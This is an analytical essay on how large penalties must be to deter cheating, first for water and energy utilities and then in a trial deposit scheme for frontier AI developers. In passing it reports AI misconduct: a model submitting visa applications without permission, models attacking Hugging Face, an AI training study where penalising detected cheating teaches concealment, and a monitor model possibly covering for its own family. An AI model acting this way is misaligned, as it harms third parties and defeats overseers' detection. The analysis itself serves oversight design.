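Suppose a firm gains G by cheating. If the regulator catches it, the firm repays G and pays a fine of F. With a chance p of getting caught, its average profit is

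(1 − p)G − pF

so cheating pays whenever

p < G / (G + F)

If a firm that gets caught only has to repay its gain, cheating is profitable on average unless the firm is certain to get caught. If it must also pay a fine equal to the gain, cheating is profitable on average when the chance of getting caught is below 50%. To deter cheating, the fine has to exceed G(1 − p)/p, where G is the gain and p is the chance of getting caught. For a gain of £10 million and a 20% chance of getting caught, the fine has to exceed £40 million.

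Ofwat (2019) valued the performance penalties that Southern Water had avoided at £91.2 million, including an allowance for the delay. The amount on top is harder to work out. Ofwat's £37.7 million penalty was made up of £31.7 million in extra rebates, a £3 million fine, and a £3 million credit because customers would get the £91.2 million back sooner than usual. The credit was not an extra payment, so the company paid £34.7 million beyond what it returned. Its break-even chance was therefore

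91.2 / (91.2 + 34.7) ≈ 72%

Edison refunded or gave up $115.7 million in rewards and bonus money and was fined $30 million, which gives a break-even chance of 79%. The percentages come from applying the rule to the regulators' figures, and neither regulator based its decision on this calculation.

| Case | Returned or forgone | Paid on top | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Water, as decided | £91.2m | £34.7m | 72% |
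| Southern Water, with the largest fine Ofwat could impose | £91.2m | £58.8m | 61% |
| Edison, as decided | $115.7m | $30m | 79% |
| Edison, with the fine it proposed | $115.7m | $2.5m | 98% |
| Edison, with the fine the judge thought warranted | $115.7m | $102m | 53% |

These thresholds are high. For a fraud that runs for seven years, as Edison's did, the overall chance of discovery reaches 79% only if the chance each year is about one in five. Even with the largest fine Ofwat could impose, 10% of the company's wastewater revenue, cheating would have been profitable at any chance of discovery below 61%.

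CPUC justified the $30 million fine by citing an earlier case in which Pacific Bell paid $15 million after overcharging customers by $34 million, and by noting that a utility worth $10 billion could afford it. It also calculated that the fine came to just under $12,000 a day over seven years, which was within the range the law allowed. None of these reasons depends on the chance of getting caught. Douglass reported that the administrative law judge had thought $102 million was warranted but set the fine at $40 million, before the commissioners cut it again. A judge who testified for Edison proposed $2.5 million, which he called "just exercise of discretion" when asked how he had arrived at it.

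### What changes the calculation

Both calculations assume that the companies returned exactly what they had gained. Edison may have returned more than it gained by cheating, since it might have earned some of its rewards honestly. If only half of the $115.7 million came from cheating, the break-even chance falls to 40%. Southern Water probably returned less than it gained, because it had also put off necessary spending at its treatment works.

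Cheating is more profitable when the penalty comes late. If a company can earn 7% a year on its money and repays a gain five years later without interest, the chance of getting caught at which cheating breaks even rises by a factor of 1.4. On Edison's figures, that would take it above 100%, so cheating would be profitable even if the company were certain to get caught. CPUC therefore ordered Edison to refund its rewards with interest, and Ofwat's £91.2 million also covered the delay. Fines usually carry no interest, so at the same 7%, a $30 million fine paid seven years later costs the company about as much as $19 million today.

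A damaged reputation works like a larger fine. If the scandal had cost Southern Water another £50 million through more expensive borrowing and lost management time, its break-even chance would have been 52%. An AI developer could also lose customers, whereas Southern Water's household customers can't switch to another sewerage company. But the developer's customers may not leave if the false report concerned a danger to other people.

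Criminal courts can add to the penalty. Including the £90 million fine that Southern Water received in 2021 would lower its break-even chance to 42%. However, that fine was for pollution, so a fair calculation would also add to G what the company saved by not treating the sewage. In *Environment Agency v Southern Water Services Limited*, the sentencing judge (Johnson, 2021) listed earlier fines of £200,000, £500,000 and £2 million and concluded that fines of that size had not changed the company's behaviour. He said that a court should normally add the offender's economic benefit to the fine, and that fines can reach 100% of a year's pre-tax profit in the worst cases.

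Southern Water's record gives little reason to trust modest fines. In 2008 Ofwat fined it £20.3 million, almost all of it for deliberately misreporting customer-service data, and the false sampling results date from 2010. In July 2026 the same judge sentenced the company for 13 further offences at two pumping stations in Kent (Johnson (2026), in *Environment Agency v Southern Water*). Most of these offences predate the £90 million fine, so they can't show whether that fine worked. But in 2016 the company had assured a court that it would staff one of the stations, Margate, day and night, and in 2018 it withdrew the staff. It said that new investment had made the site more reliable and denied that it was saving money. The judge found no documented decision that justified the change, and treated the failure as deliberate.

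### Fines that a company cannot pay

The break-even rule suggests that a regulator with weak detection should impose very large fines. But a company in financial trouble may not be able to pay them, and the regulator may not want to force it to.

In May 2025 Ofwat imposed penalties on Thames Water of £104.5 million for failures in its wastewater business and £18.2 million for improper dividends. The company was already struggling to stay solvent and asked for more time. Under the payment plan in its *Investigations update* (2025), Thames had to pay 20% (£24.5 million) by the end of September. The rest was due 30 days after a financial restructuring or after leaving special administration, a form of insolvency that keeps the water running, and by March 2030 at the latest. In November a government letter, *Letter from Lord Katz to Baroness Blower* (Katz, 2025), confirmed that Thames had paid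 the 20%. If the remaining £98.2 million carries no interest, waiting until 2030 reduces its real cost to the company by about a quarter.

The campaign group River Action called Thames Water's payment plan for its fines a "sweetheart deal", according to The Independent's *Thames Water agrees new £122m fine payment plan*. Ofwat replied that the plan still held the company to account (Henley Standard, *Payment plan for Thames Water’s £128m fine still 'holds company to account’*, 2025). Ofwat had few good options. A Sky News report carried by Great Yorkshire Radio said that a rescue in which lenders would put in about £5 billion might depend on how Ofwat handled the fines. Lenders have little reason to put new money into a company if much of it will go on penalties for past behaviour.

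More than a year later, Thames Water still had no agreed rescue. Its debt reached £19.81 billion in September 2026, and its pre-tax profit for the previous six months fell to £156 million, from £414 million a year earlier (EconoTimes' *Thames Water Debt Reaches £19.81 Billion as Ofwat Reviews Rescue Plan* (2026)). The 2025 penalties equal about 0.6% of that debt, which shows that a fine can be difficult to collect even when it is small relative to what the company owes.

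Under the latest proposal, senior creditors would provide £3.5 billion of equity, write off £6.4 billion of debt and give the government a "golden share" with veto powers, according to Reuters' *Thames Water's creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026). Thames's board has recommended the plan, but Ofwat had not decided on it by December 2, according to Wraight's *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat* (2026). The plan also sets aside £1.47 billion for future fines, as EconoTimes' *Lenders Propose £10 Billion Package to Avert Thames Water Nationalization* (2026) reports. This reserve would let Ofwat fine Thames without threatening its solvency. The fines could still deter if any money left over went back to investors, because each fine would reduce the amount they received. If the reserve could only be spent on fines, investors would lose nothing until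 it ran out.

Ofwat's difficulty was partly political. Special administration would protect customers even if the owners lost everything, so the government could in principle let a large fine bankrupt a water company. In the 2021 sentencing, Johnson said that putting an offender out of business may be acceptable in some bad cases. But the economist Dieter Helm argues in *Water after the Cunliffe Commission* that ministers resisted special administration because they feared their own MPs would then push for nationalisation. A fine deters a company less if the company expects the government to rescue it.

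### Limits on rewards

Regulators limit rewards as well as penalties, partly because the baseline may be wrong. In Ofgem's first RIIO controls, companies earned large sums by beating easy targets. Large profits also create political pressure to tighten a deal early, which makes the regulator's next promise harder to believe. Limiting rewards also reduces the gain from cheating, and so the fine needed to deter it. If companies that cheat have a 20% chance of getting caught and lose the reward when they are, deterring them takes a £40 million fine for a £10 million reward, or a £200 million fine for a £50 million reward.

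A limit on penalties protects companies from ruinous losses. Southern Water accepts this purpose in *Delivering Outcomes for Customers*, its response to Ofwat's draft price decision, but complains that new rules would raise its maximum penalties by about £192 million over five years. The company had an obvious interest in lower limits, but a regulator also has to avoid setting penalties so large that it would never collect them.

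The drawback of a limit is that further effort stops paying once a company reaches it. Edison's reward for customer satisfaction stopped growing when 72% of scores were in the top category, and its penalty stopped growing when only 56% were. At 50%, Edison could let service get worse without a larger penalty, and improving service would reduce the penalty only if the share rose above 56%.

Sharing unexpected profits avoids this sudden stop. Suppose customers receive half of any profit above £90 million, and a company's managers could save £10 million but will do so only if the company keeps at least £6 million of it. If profit before the saving is £70 million, the company would keep all £10 million, so they make the saving. If profit is already £100 million, the company would keep only £5 million, so they don't. Above the £90 million threshold, the company may also become careless with money,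 because £1 million of unnecessary spending costs shareholders only £500,000. Sharing therefore works best where most of a very high profit is likely to come from luck or a bad baseline.

### The largest fines for AI developers

The state laws set fixed maximum fines for frontier developers, while the EU's maximum rises with the company's revenue. The table compares these maximums with the $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected for 2025, according to Goldstein and Salib.

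| Law | Maximum fine | Time to earn it at $13 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 40 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 40 minutes; 2 hours |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |

Suppose a developer skips a month of required testing and earns $60 million by releasing its model 30 days early. The fines don't include repayment of the gain, so cheating pays whenever the chance of getting caught is less than the gain divided by the fine. Under California's law, the developer would come out ahead even if it were certain to be fined, unless a court found at least 60 separate violations. The EU's maximum fine would be $390 million, enough to deter the developer if it had more than a 15% chance of getting caught and the Commission was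 willing to impose something close to the maximum.

The state fines may still matter because a violation brings bad publicity and can help people who sue. Legislators could strengthen the penalties most simply by making developers give up whatever they gained from a violation, in addition to paying the fine. But as with utilities, somebody would have to estimate the gain.

### Harm larger than the company

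Raising a fine has no further effect once it exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion could spend $5 billion a year on precautions that reduce its annual risk of a $5 trillion catastrophe from 0.4% to 0.2%. The precautions would save society an average of $10 billion a year, twice what they cost. But the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so the precautions would save it an average of only $1 billion a year, and it would not buy them.

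A fine of $1 trillion or even $10 trillion would change nothing in this example. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*, because the damages it could owe exceed what anyone could collect from it. Limited liability protects the shareholders' other wealth, so they can lose only what they invested. The company may also have far less to pay with than its share price suggests, because much of its value lies in future profits that a catastrophe would destroy.

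The usual alternatives are to use another party's money, collect the developer's money in advance, or stop the dangerous activity before it causes harm.

### Required insurance

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would examine developers and charge more for greater risk. Unlike a certifier hired by a developer, an insurer that underestimated a model's risk would have to pay the resulting claims. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but it would not have to judge the models itself.

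Weil's best historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned and needed an honest assessment of how safe electricity was. An AI insurer could similarly review a developer before each major training run and charge extra for models that are hard to evaluate, which would give developers a reason to be more open.

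Sceptics doubt that anyone can price a catastrophe that has never happened. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before any had been lost, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. In Weil's view, insurers need only a price at which they are willing to sell cover, and they can set it high when they are unsure. This is a good answer for moderate harms. But satellite launches failed often enough for insurers to learn from their pricing mistakes, while an insurer could underprice AI catastrophes for decades without finding out.

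Insurance premiums also reflect only the losses covered. If the developer in the example had to carry $20 billion of cover, the precautions would reduce the fair premium by 0.2% of that, or $40 million a year, but would cost $5 billion. Cover on this scale makes the most difference to what victims can collect when the developer is small. For a large developer with money of its own, the main benefit is the insurer's inspections.

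Weil accepts that private insurance can't cover the worst cases, and notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He would keep public oversight for those risks, make insurers disclose their assessments, and hold them liable for false ones. He also suggests that all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. If five developers were each worth $500 billion, up to $2.5 trillion would be available to pay a judgment, and each developer would have a reason to care about the others' precautions. However, the Act also caps the nuclear industry's total liability, so victims or taxpayers would still bear part of the largest losses.

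Weil also proposes awarding punitive damages after near misses. If an escape had a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, the developer would pay $50 billion, which it might be able to afford. But the 1% would be a guess, and a developer facing a bill of that size would have a strong reason to hide its near misses.

### Deposits, delays and bans

A deposit avoids having to collect a fine from a company in trouble. An overseer could require $2 billion before a release and return it after three years if the developer has kept to the rules. If the developer could earn 10% on the money and the overseer pays 4%, the deposit costs the developer $120 million a year. A large company could manage this more easily than a small one, so deposits should depend on the risk of the model. The overseer should return the money when outsiders have completed the required checks, because returning it simply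 when nobody has reported an incident would give the developer a financial reason not to report one.

The deposit also has to be real money. American law has required coal companies to guarantee the cost of restoring mined land since 1977, but some states accepted large companies' own promises to pay as the guarantee. Several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. No deposit can exceed what the developer can raise, so deposits don't solve the problem of harms too large for the company to pay for.

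Delaying a release hurts a developer immediately, whatever its finances. Delay can also prevent harm if the overseer uses the time to finish its checks. The main objection, which also underlies OpenAI's clause about rivals, is that one company's restraint achieves little if a careless competitor releases a similar model. Delay also keeps useful products from customers and does nothing about models the developer already uses internally. An overseer can limit these drawbacks by ending the delay as soon as the developer completes a published list of checks.

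A developer may decide that breaking a rule is worth the resulting fine or delay. A flat prohibition makes more sense for harms too large for anyone to compensate. For example, an overseer could forbid the release of any model that gives novices serious help with biological weapons, however large a fine the developer would be willing to pay. Bailey argues for transparency on the grounds that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. That argument applies strongly to bans, since a badly drawn one could block harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Bans should therefore be few and based on results that an outsider can test. They also require stronger enforcement than fines alone, such as the power to order a model switched off and personal penalties for executives who ignore the order.

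### When a heavier penalty leads to concealment

Heavy penalties can lead companies to conceal violations if the overseer is poor at finding hidden ones. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) found the same problem in a mathematical model of AI training, where penalizing the cheating that a monitor detects can teach a system to hide it.

Suppose a developer gains $40 million by breaking a rule. It has a 50% chance of getting caught if it breaks the rule openly, and a 10% chance if it spends $20 million to hide the violation. The penalty in the table includes any repayment.

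| Penalty ($m) | Chance of catching a hidden violation | Profit if open ($m) | Profit if hidden ($m) | Developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 25 | 17 | Break the rule openly |
| 100 | 10% | −10 | 10 | Break it and hide it |
| 300 | 10% | −110 | −10 | Comply |
| 100 | 30% | −10 | −10 | Comply |

Raising the penalty from $30 million to $100 million doesn't stop the violation, and the overseer now has only a 10% chance of learning about it. The overseer would probably see fewer violations and might conclude that the penalty was working. A $300 million penalty would make the developer comply, but so would a $100 million penalty with a 30% chance of catching a hidden violation. Better detection is usually the safer choice, since the developer may not be able to pay the larger penalty and a court may not impose it.

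The chance of detection also affects whether a company will confess. Pacific Coast Business Times' *Edison pays the price for mistakes* notes that Edison argued for a smaller penalty because it had reported the problem itself. A discount for confessing is sensible, but it can't do much alone. A company that confesses and escapes the whole fine still has to repay G, while one that stays silent expects to pay p(G + F). Confessing is cheaper only if p exceeds G/(G + F), the same threshold as before. On Edison's figures, a company that put its chance of getting caught below 79% would expect to save money by staying silent, even if the regulator waived the entire fine for confessing.

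## A trial scheme for one AI developer, tested against known gaming

An overseer can look for weaknesses in a scheme on paper before any developer can exploit them. This example covers one imaginary frontier developer. Its figures, including the costs, payments, targets and chances of detection, are invented unless a source is named.

### The deposit and the duties

The developer must deposit $300 million with a public overseer before it can release any model. The overseer holds $200 million as security for any fine and returns the other $100 million at the end of the year if the developer achieves two results that outsiders can verify. The developer then tops up the deposit for the next year.

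- Reporting serious incidents on time returns up to $50 million. Inspectors read a random sample of the developer's logs and estimate what share of its incidents it reported on time. The developer gets the full amount at 90% or more, nothing at 50% or less, and $1.25 million for each point in between.
- Agreement with independent reruns returns up to $50 million. The overseer chooses the safety tests and the developer files its results. An outside evaluator then repeats the tests with new questions. The developer gets the full amount if the results differ by no more than 2 percentage points. It loses $6.25 million for each further point, and gets nothing at 10 points.

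A developer that reports 80% of its incidents on time and whose test results are 4 points too high gets back $37.5 million for each measure, or $75 million in total.

A report is on time if the developer sends it within 17 days of the incident, which allows 14 days to search the records and three to send a short notice. The deadline runs from the incident, not its discovery, so the developer gains nothing by not looking. Serious incidents include any case in which a model enters a system, or submits a form to an outside body, without permission. This deadline would be demanding. On October 8, 2026, Anthropic told the US State Department that a model it was testing had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*), so all 20 reports would have been late.

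Other duties carry no payment. The developer must give inspectors access to its logs, computing records and unreleased models. It must also meet a minimum standard for safeguards before each release and spend at least 20,000 staff hours a year looking for dangers that the standard tests don't cover. If it refuses any of these duties, the overseer blocks its next release. If access were paid for, the developer could keep inspectors out by giving up the money. The duties apply to the whole company, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends, because some risks, such as sabotage by an employee, don't come from the properties of any one model.

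The overseer passes any money it withholds to the treasury, so it gains nothing by finding fault. A separate levy on developers pays for the inspectors.

*Resourced Authority* (2026) also uses a bond, which the operator of an AI agent loses if the agent causes verified harm. That works for harms that happen fairly often. Catastrophes are rare, so even a careless developer would get a bond against them back almost every year. This scheme therefore pays for prompt reports and accurate tests instead.

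Neither kind of bond would cover much of the damage from a catastrophe. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which would raise money from investors to cover such damage. The developer pays the investors regularly, and they lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. This could help compensate victims, but it would deter carelessness only if investors charged careless developers more.

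### When honesty pays

Suppose it costs the developer $60 million a year to comply properly and $5 million to fake both results. An honest developer gets back the full $100 million and comes out ahead by

100 − 60 = $40 million

Faking without getting caught leaves the developer with 100 − 5 = $95 million. If the overseer catches it and there is no fine, the developer gets nothing back and has still spent the $5 million. With a chance p of getting caught, faking is worth on average

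95(1 − p) − 5p = 95 − 100p

Honesty pays better when 40 is more than 95 − 100p, which means that p must be above 55%.

Now add the $200 million fine. Getting caught costs the developer $205 million, so faking is worth

95(1 − p) − 205p = 95 − 300p

Honesty pays better when p is above 55/300, or about 18%.

| Chance of getting caught | Honest ($m) | Faking, no fine ($m) | Faking, $200m fine ($m) |
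|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 85 | 65 |
| 20% | 40 | 75 | 35 |
| 40% | 40 | 55 | −25 |
| 60% | 40 | 35 | −85 |

This is the break-even rule again, except that an honest developer also gets its $100 million back. A developer that cheats therefore gains only the $55 million it saves by faking.

Mistakes by inspectors raise the threshold. If they wrongly accuse an honest developer 2% of the time, and it then loses the payment and pays the fine, honesty is worth $6 million less on average and is the more profitable choice only when p is above 20%.

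The overseer also doesn't know what compliance costs. If complying costs another developer $110 million, it would lose $10 million by doing so. That developer would do better to fake the results if its chance of getting caught is below 32%, and otherwise to give up the $100 million. To deter both developers from faking, the overseer therefore needs a detection rate above 32%, not 18%.

### A padded baseline

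Utilities exaggerated their forecasts because regulators used those forecasts to set allowances. This scheme doesn't base any payment on a forecast. A developer can't get a larger reward from customers or taxpayers by claiming that compliance will cost $90 million, because the money at stake is its own.

But the developer can try to lower the minimum standard for safeguards. It might tell the overseer that no company can block more than 80% of attacks, even though its own engineers expect to block 95%. The overseer should set the minimum after testing several developers' models itself, rather than start from developers' own safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the features these frameworks share. They are useful drafts, but each developer wrote its own.

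Inspectors can detect padding by comparing what the developer tells the overseer with what it tells its board and investors. If it plans internally for a repair to take five days but tells the overseer 30, it has to explain the difference. The scheme remains vulnerable if every developer has weak safeguards, because then neither the tests nor the internal plans will show how much better those safeguards could be.

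### Savings timed around the reset

A developer might make an effort only when the overseer is about to measure it. A late burst of effort earns little, because the sample covers the whole year and the overseer picks the dates of the reruns at random. Suppose the developer reports 95% of incidents on time in the last quarter and 60% in the other three. If each quarter has the same number of incidents, the average is about 69%, and the developer gets back $23 million of the possible $50 million.

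To avoid the ratchet effect, the overseer announces three years of targets in advance and doesn't change them in response to the developer's results. The developer must report 90% of incidents on time in the first year, 92% in the second and 94% in the third.

A sign of this attack would be that the developer assigns more staff and computing to monitoring before each measurement and cuts back afterwards. Random measurement dates should make this pattern rare, so if it appears, the developer may be getting advance notice of the dates.

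Release dates are harder to protect from gaming, because a developer can hurry a model out in December if the minimum standard for safeguards tightens in January. A three-year schedule may also be out of date within months. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposes that developers tell the federal government every quarter how far they have automated AI research, and report material changes within four business days. These reports would give the overseer grounds to revise the schedule early, but each unplanned revision makes the next schedule less believable.

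### Effort moved to what is measured

Suppose the developer has 20 researchers looking for unknown dangers. If it moves 10 of them to incident reporting, the share of incidents it reports on time rises from 80% to 88%, and it gets back another $10 million. It gets no money back for searching for unknown dangers, however useful that work is.

The required 20,000 hours limit this because they amount to about ten full-time researchers, so the developer can move ten of the 20 people but not all of them. A warning sign would be a search team that stays at exactly the minimum and finds nothing new while outside researchers keep finding kinds of problems the team never looked for.

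The scheme resists this attack least well. An inspector can count hours but can't easily tell whether the developer gave the work to its best researchers or its worst. Raising the minimum would protect more time but wouldn't solve that problem. If the search is still weak after a year or two, the overseer should reduce the payments.

### False data

A developer can fake a good reporting record by hiding incidents. Suppose it hides 20 in a year, and inspectors read a random 1% of all the sessions in which its models ran. If each incident took place in a different session, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

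1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18.2%

This is just below the 18.3% needed to make honesty more profitable than dishonesty. A 2% sample raises the chance to 33%, and a 4% sample raises it to 56%.

Inspectors also have to recognise an incident and prove that the developer hid it. If they do both in half of the cases where the sample includes an incident, a 2% sample gives only a 17% chance of catching the developer, and the developer profits from hiding incidents. They would need to read about 2.3% of the sessions to make honesty more profitable. For a developer with 10 million sessions a month, that is 230,000, so the inspectors would need software to find the suspicious ones.

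That software will probably be another AI model, so inspectors have to choose whose model to use. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, METR investigated using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one involved in the attack (Stan 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). In this scheme, inspectors buy their own computing with money from the levy and use another company's model where they can, because a model might miss the same things as another model from its family, or be less likely to report it.

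The developer must file its test results before the evaluator's rerun starts, so it can't copy the evaluator's figure. Results that agree too closely are suspicious, because the developer may have learned the evaluator's questions in advance. If each side makes 1,000 attempts to break safeguards that stop about 95% of attacks, chance alone should make the results differ by about 0.8 points on average. Four reruns in a row that each differ by less than 0.2 points would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

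Inspectors need a reason to look hard. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways of paying private regulators: a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, and a regular payment that the government takes back if it later discovers wrongdoing they should have prevented. A bounty pays nothing when companies behave well, so inspectors may struggle to keep skilled staff. This scheme therefore pays a fixed fee but holds back a third of it for two years. Inspectors lose that third if a second evaluator finds false data they should have noticed.

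The scheme can still miss incidents that are never logged. Comparing the logs with computing records will reveal missing sessions, but not a harmful action within a session that the software recorded as normal.

### Lobbying to soften the rules

Suppose a narrower definition of "serious incident" would cut the developer's compliance costs from $60 million to $20 million a year. Over five years it would save $200 million, so it could spend heavily on lobbying for the change and still profit. The scheme makes such lobbying harder by setting the definition, the deposit and the fine in law. The overseer also discloses its meetings with developers and estimates how much each proposed change would save them.

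If lobbying has succeeded, payments to the developer will rise after a rule change even though inspectors find as many harmful events in the logs as before. To allow this comparison, the overseer should keep counting events under the old definition for at least two years.

Pressure can also come from inside government. The US centre that tests AI models for safety is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its staff have recently been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). This may help officials coordinate, but a tester who expects the White House to care about a company's success has a reason to soften a bad result.

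Rules that depend on the executive alone are also easy to change. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the visa applications prompted the first action of a White House task force on AI. The task force told AI companies that they must report and fix such incidents, but Aydogan notes that it did not specify any penalties. A law would be harder to weaken quietly, but a legislature could still repeal it, and the scheme cannot prevent that.

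### Fixed rules and inspection

One alternative to the deposit scheme is a licence with fixed rules and regular inspection but no rewards. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a similar system in which private verifiers may eventually help examine developers, but the government "alone imposes every binding consequence". The group also wants a defined procedure for pausing, restricting or prohibiting a model in the most serious cases. Illinois has adopted part of this approach by requiring frontier developers to have annual independent audits (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

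*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a Chinese technical standard with very specific fixed rules. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The second limit stops a model from passing by refusing everything, but a developer can still train the model specifically to pass the test. A provider can also pass a list of separate requirements by mixing models that would each fail on their own, as Singh and colleagues described.

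Rules without rewards can still raise spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that supplies AI to several competing businesses. The supplier may invest too little in safety because those businesses keep part of the benefit. An enforced minimum standard increases investment, though a very strict one may drive the supplier out of the market. The model covers everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes, and a real overseer can't count on enforcing its minimum every time.

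A large enough fine would deter faking as well as the deposit does. Suppose there is no reward and the fine is $300 million. An honest developer spends $60 million, while one that fakes spends $5 million and pays an average of $300p million in fines. Honesty is cheaper when p is above 55/300, the same 18% as before. The deposit is more practical because the overseer already holds the money and can keep $20 million for a mediocre result without proving that anyone broke a rule.

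### Private certification with liability protection

The other rival scheme offers developers protection from lawsuits if a private body certifies them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives a detailed version, in which a government commission licenses several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers can choose whether to join, and those that do are protected from claims for damages when a customer misuses their model. They lose the protection if they are reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful, and it doesn't cover harm from their own use of a model, such as the model escaping during testing.

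Ball argues that nobody expects a telephone company to compensate victims of phone fraud, and that AI is becoming a similarly basic technology. Lawsuits also set standards haphazardly, through judges and juries who know little about AI. The comparison with telephones is weaker for a model that can give a novice expert help with a weapon, since a telephone supplies no expertise. Ball considers limiting the protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million.

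California has moved towards private verification. Its legislature passed SB 813, which requires the state to certify independent verifiers by January 1, 2028, according to Stan. A companion measure, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors from offering audits, according to the Transparency Coalition.

How much liability protection is worth to a developer depends on how many lawsuits would succeed without it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that secrecy at AI companies makes it difficult to establish who is liable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that developers are unlikely to be held liable for some harms that arise from many AI systems interacting, because nobody can show which system was the cause. A draft bill described in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*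 would make it easier to sue developers, which would make certification more attractive.

Protection from misuse claims is also worth most to careless developers. If certification costs $60 million a year, a careful developer that expects claims to cost it $30 million a year will not seek it. A careless developer that expects claims to cost $150 million a year gains $90 million a year if it can find a certifier that will accept it.

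To discourage lenient certification, Ball proposes that developers lose their protection when the government revokes their certifier's licence. This gives developers a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. But Institute for Security and Technology (2026) estimates that there are roughly five frontier developers. If one certifier covers three of them, revoking its licence would punish two companies for the failure of the third, so the government may hesitate to do it. The institute suggests that with so few developers, direct government assessment could be faster and more independent.

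### The three schemes under attack

| Attack | Deposit scheme | Fixed rules and inspection | Private certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded baseline | Forecasts don't affect payments, but the minimum standard is exposed | Exposed, because developers supply much of the evidence about what is achievable | Exposed, because developers can choose the certifier with the easiest standard |
| Timing around the reset | Random dates and a published schedule help, but developers can rush releases | Surprise inspections help, but developers can rush releases | Weak if audits come once a year on dates the developer knows |
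| Effort moved to what is measured | Most exposed, because scores earn money | Least exposed, though developers will still concentrate on what inspectors check | Exposed, though certifiers with different tests may notice different problems |
| False data | Strong if inspectors catch enough of it | Equally strong with the same inspectors and a large enough fine | Deceit ends the protection, but the certifier may prefer not to find it |
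| Lobbying | Exposed, especially the definition of an incident | Exposed, especially the conditions for a licence | Exposed at both the government commission and the certifiers |

The best argument for the deposit scheme is that it gives a developer a reason to volunteer bad news. Under fixed rules, reporting an incident can only hurt the developer. With the deposit scheme, the developer gets money back for reporting a problem promptly, even an embarrassing one.

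Fixed rules are simpler. They don't tie payment to a score, so they don't draw researchers away from unmeasured work, and the overseer doesn't have to calculate a payment from uncertain results. They also suit dangers that no payment should excuse.

Private certification makes the most sense if governments can't hire enough people who understand frontier models. Several certifiers could try different methods at once, and Hadfield and Clark expect competition to attract investment in new tools for testing AI. In their version, developers must hire a licensed regulator, so careful developers can't opt out. A government could adopt that requirement without giving anyone protection from lawsuits.

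An overseer doesn't have to choose between fixed rules and the deposit scheme at the start, because the scheme already contains fixed rules. The overseer should begin with the required duties and run the sampling and reruns for a year without payments. If its inspectors can't find a reasonable share of the false entries that a second team plants in copies of the logs, adding $100 million will mainly give the developer a reason to cheat.

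### A checklist for a real proposal

Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. These questions should expose the worst designs:

1. What does honest compliance cost, what does faking cost, and how likely must detection be before honesty pays? Has anyone tested whether inspectors can achieve that?
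2. Can the overseer collect the penalty from a company in trouble?
3. Who chooses the tests, the dates and the inspectors, and who pays for them?
4. Does a missing record count against the developer?
5. Which important work earns nothing under the scheme, and what stops the developer from cutting it?
6. Can a developer loosen a standard in time to release the model that would have failed it?
7. How much would each developer save from a narrower definition or a later deadline, and who would notice the change?
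8. If developers get protection from lawsuits, who loses the right to sue, and would careful developers still want to join?
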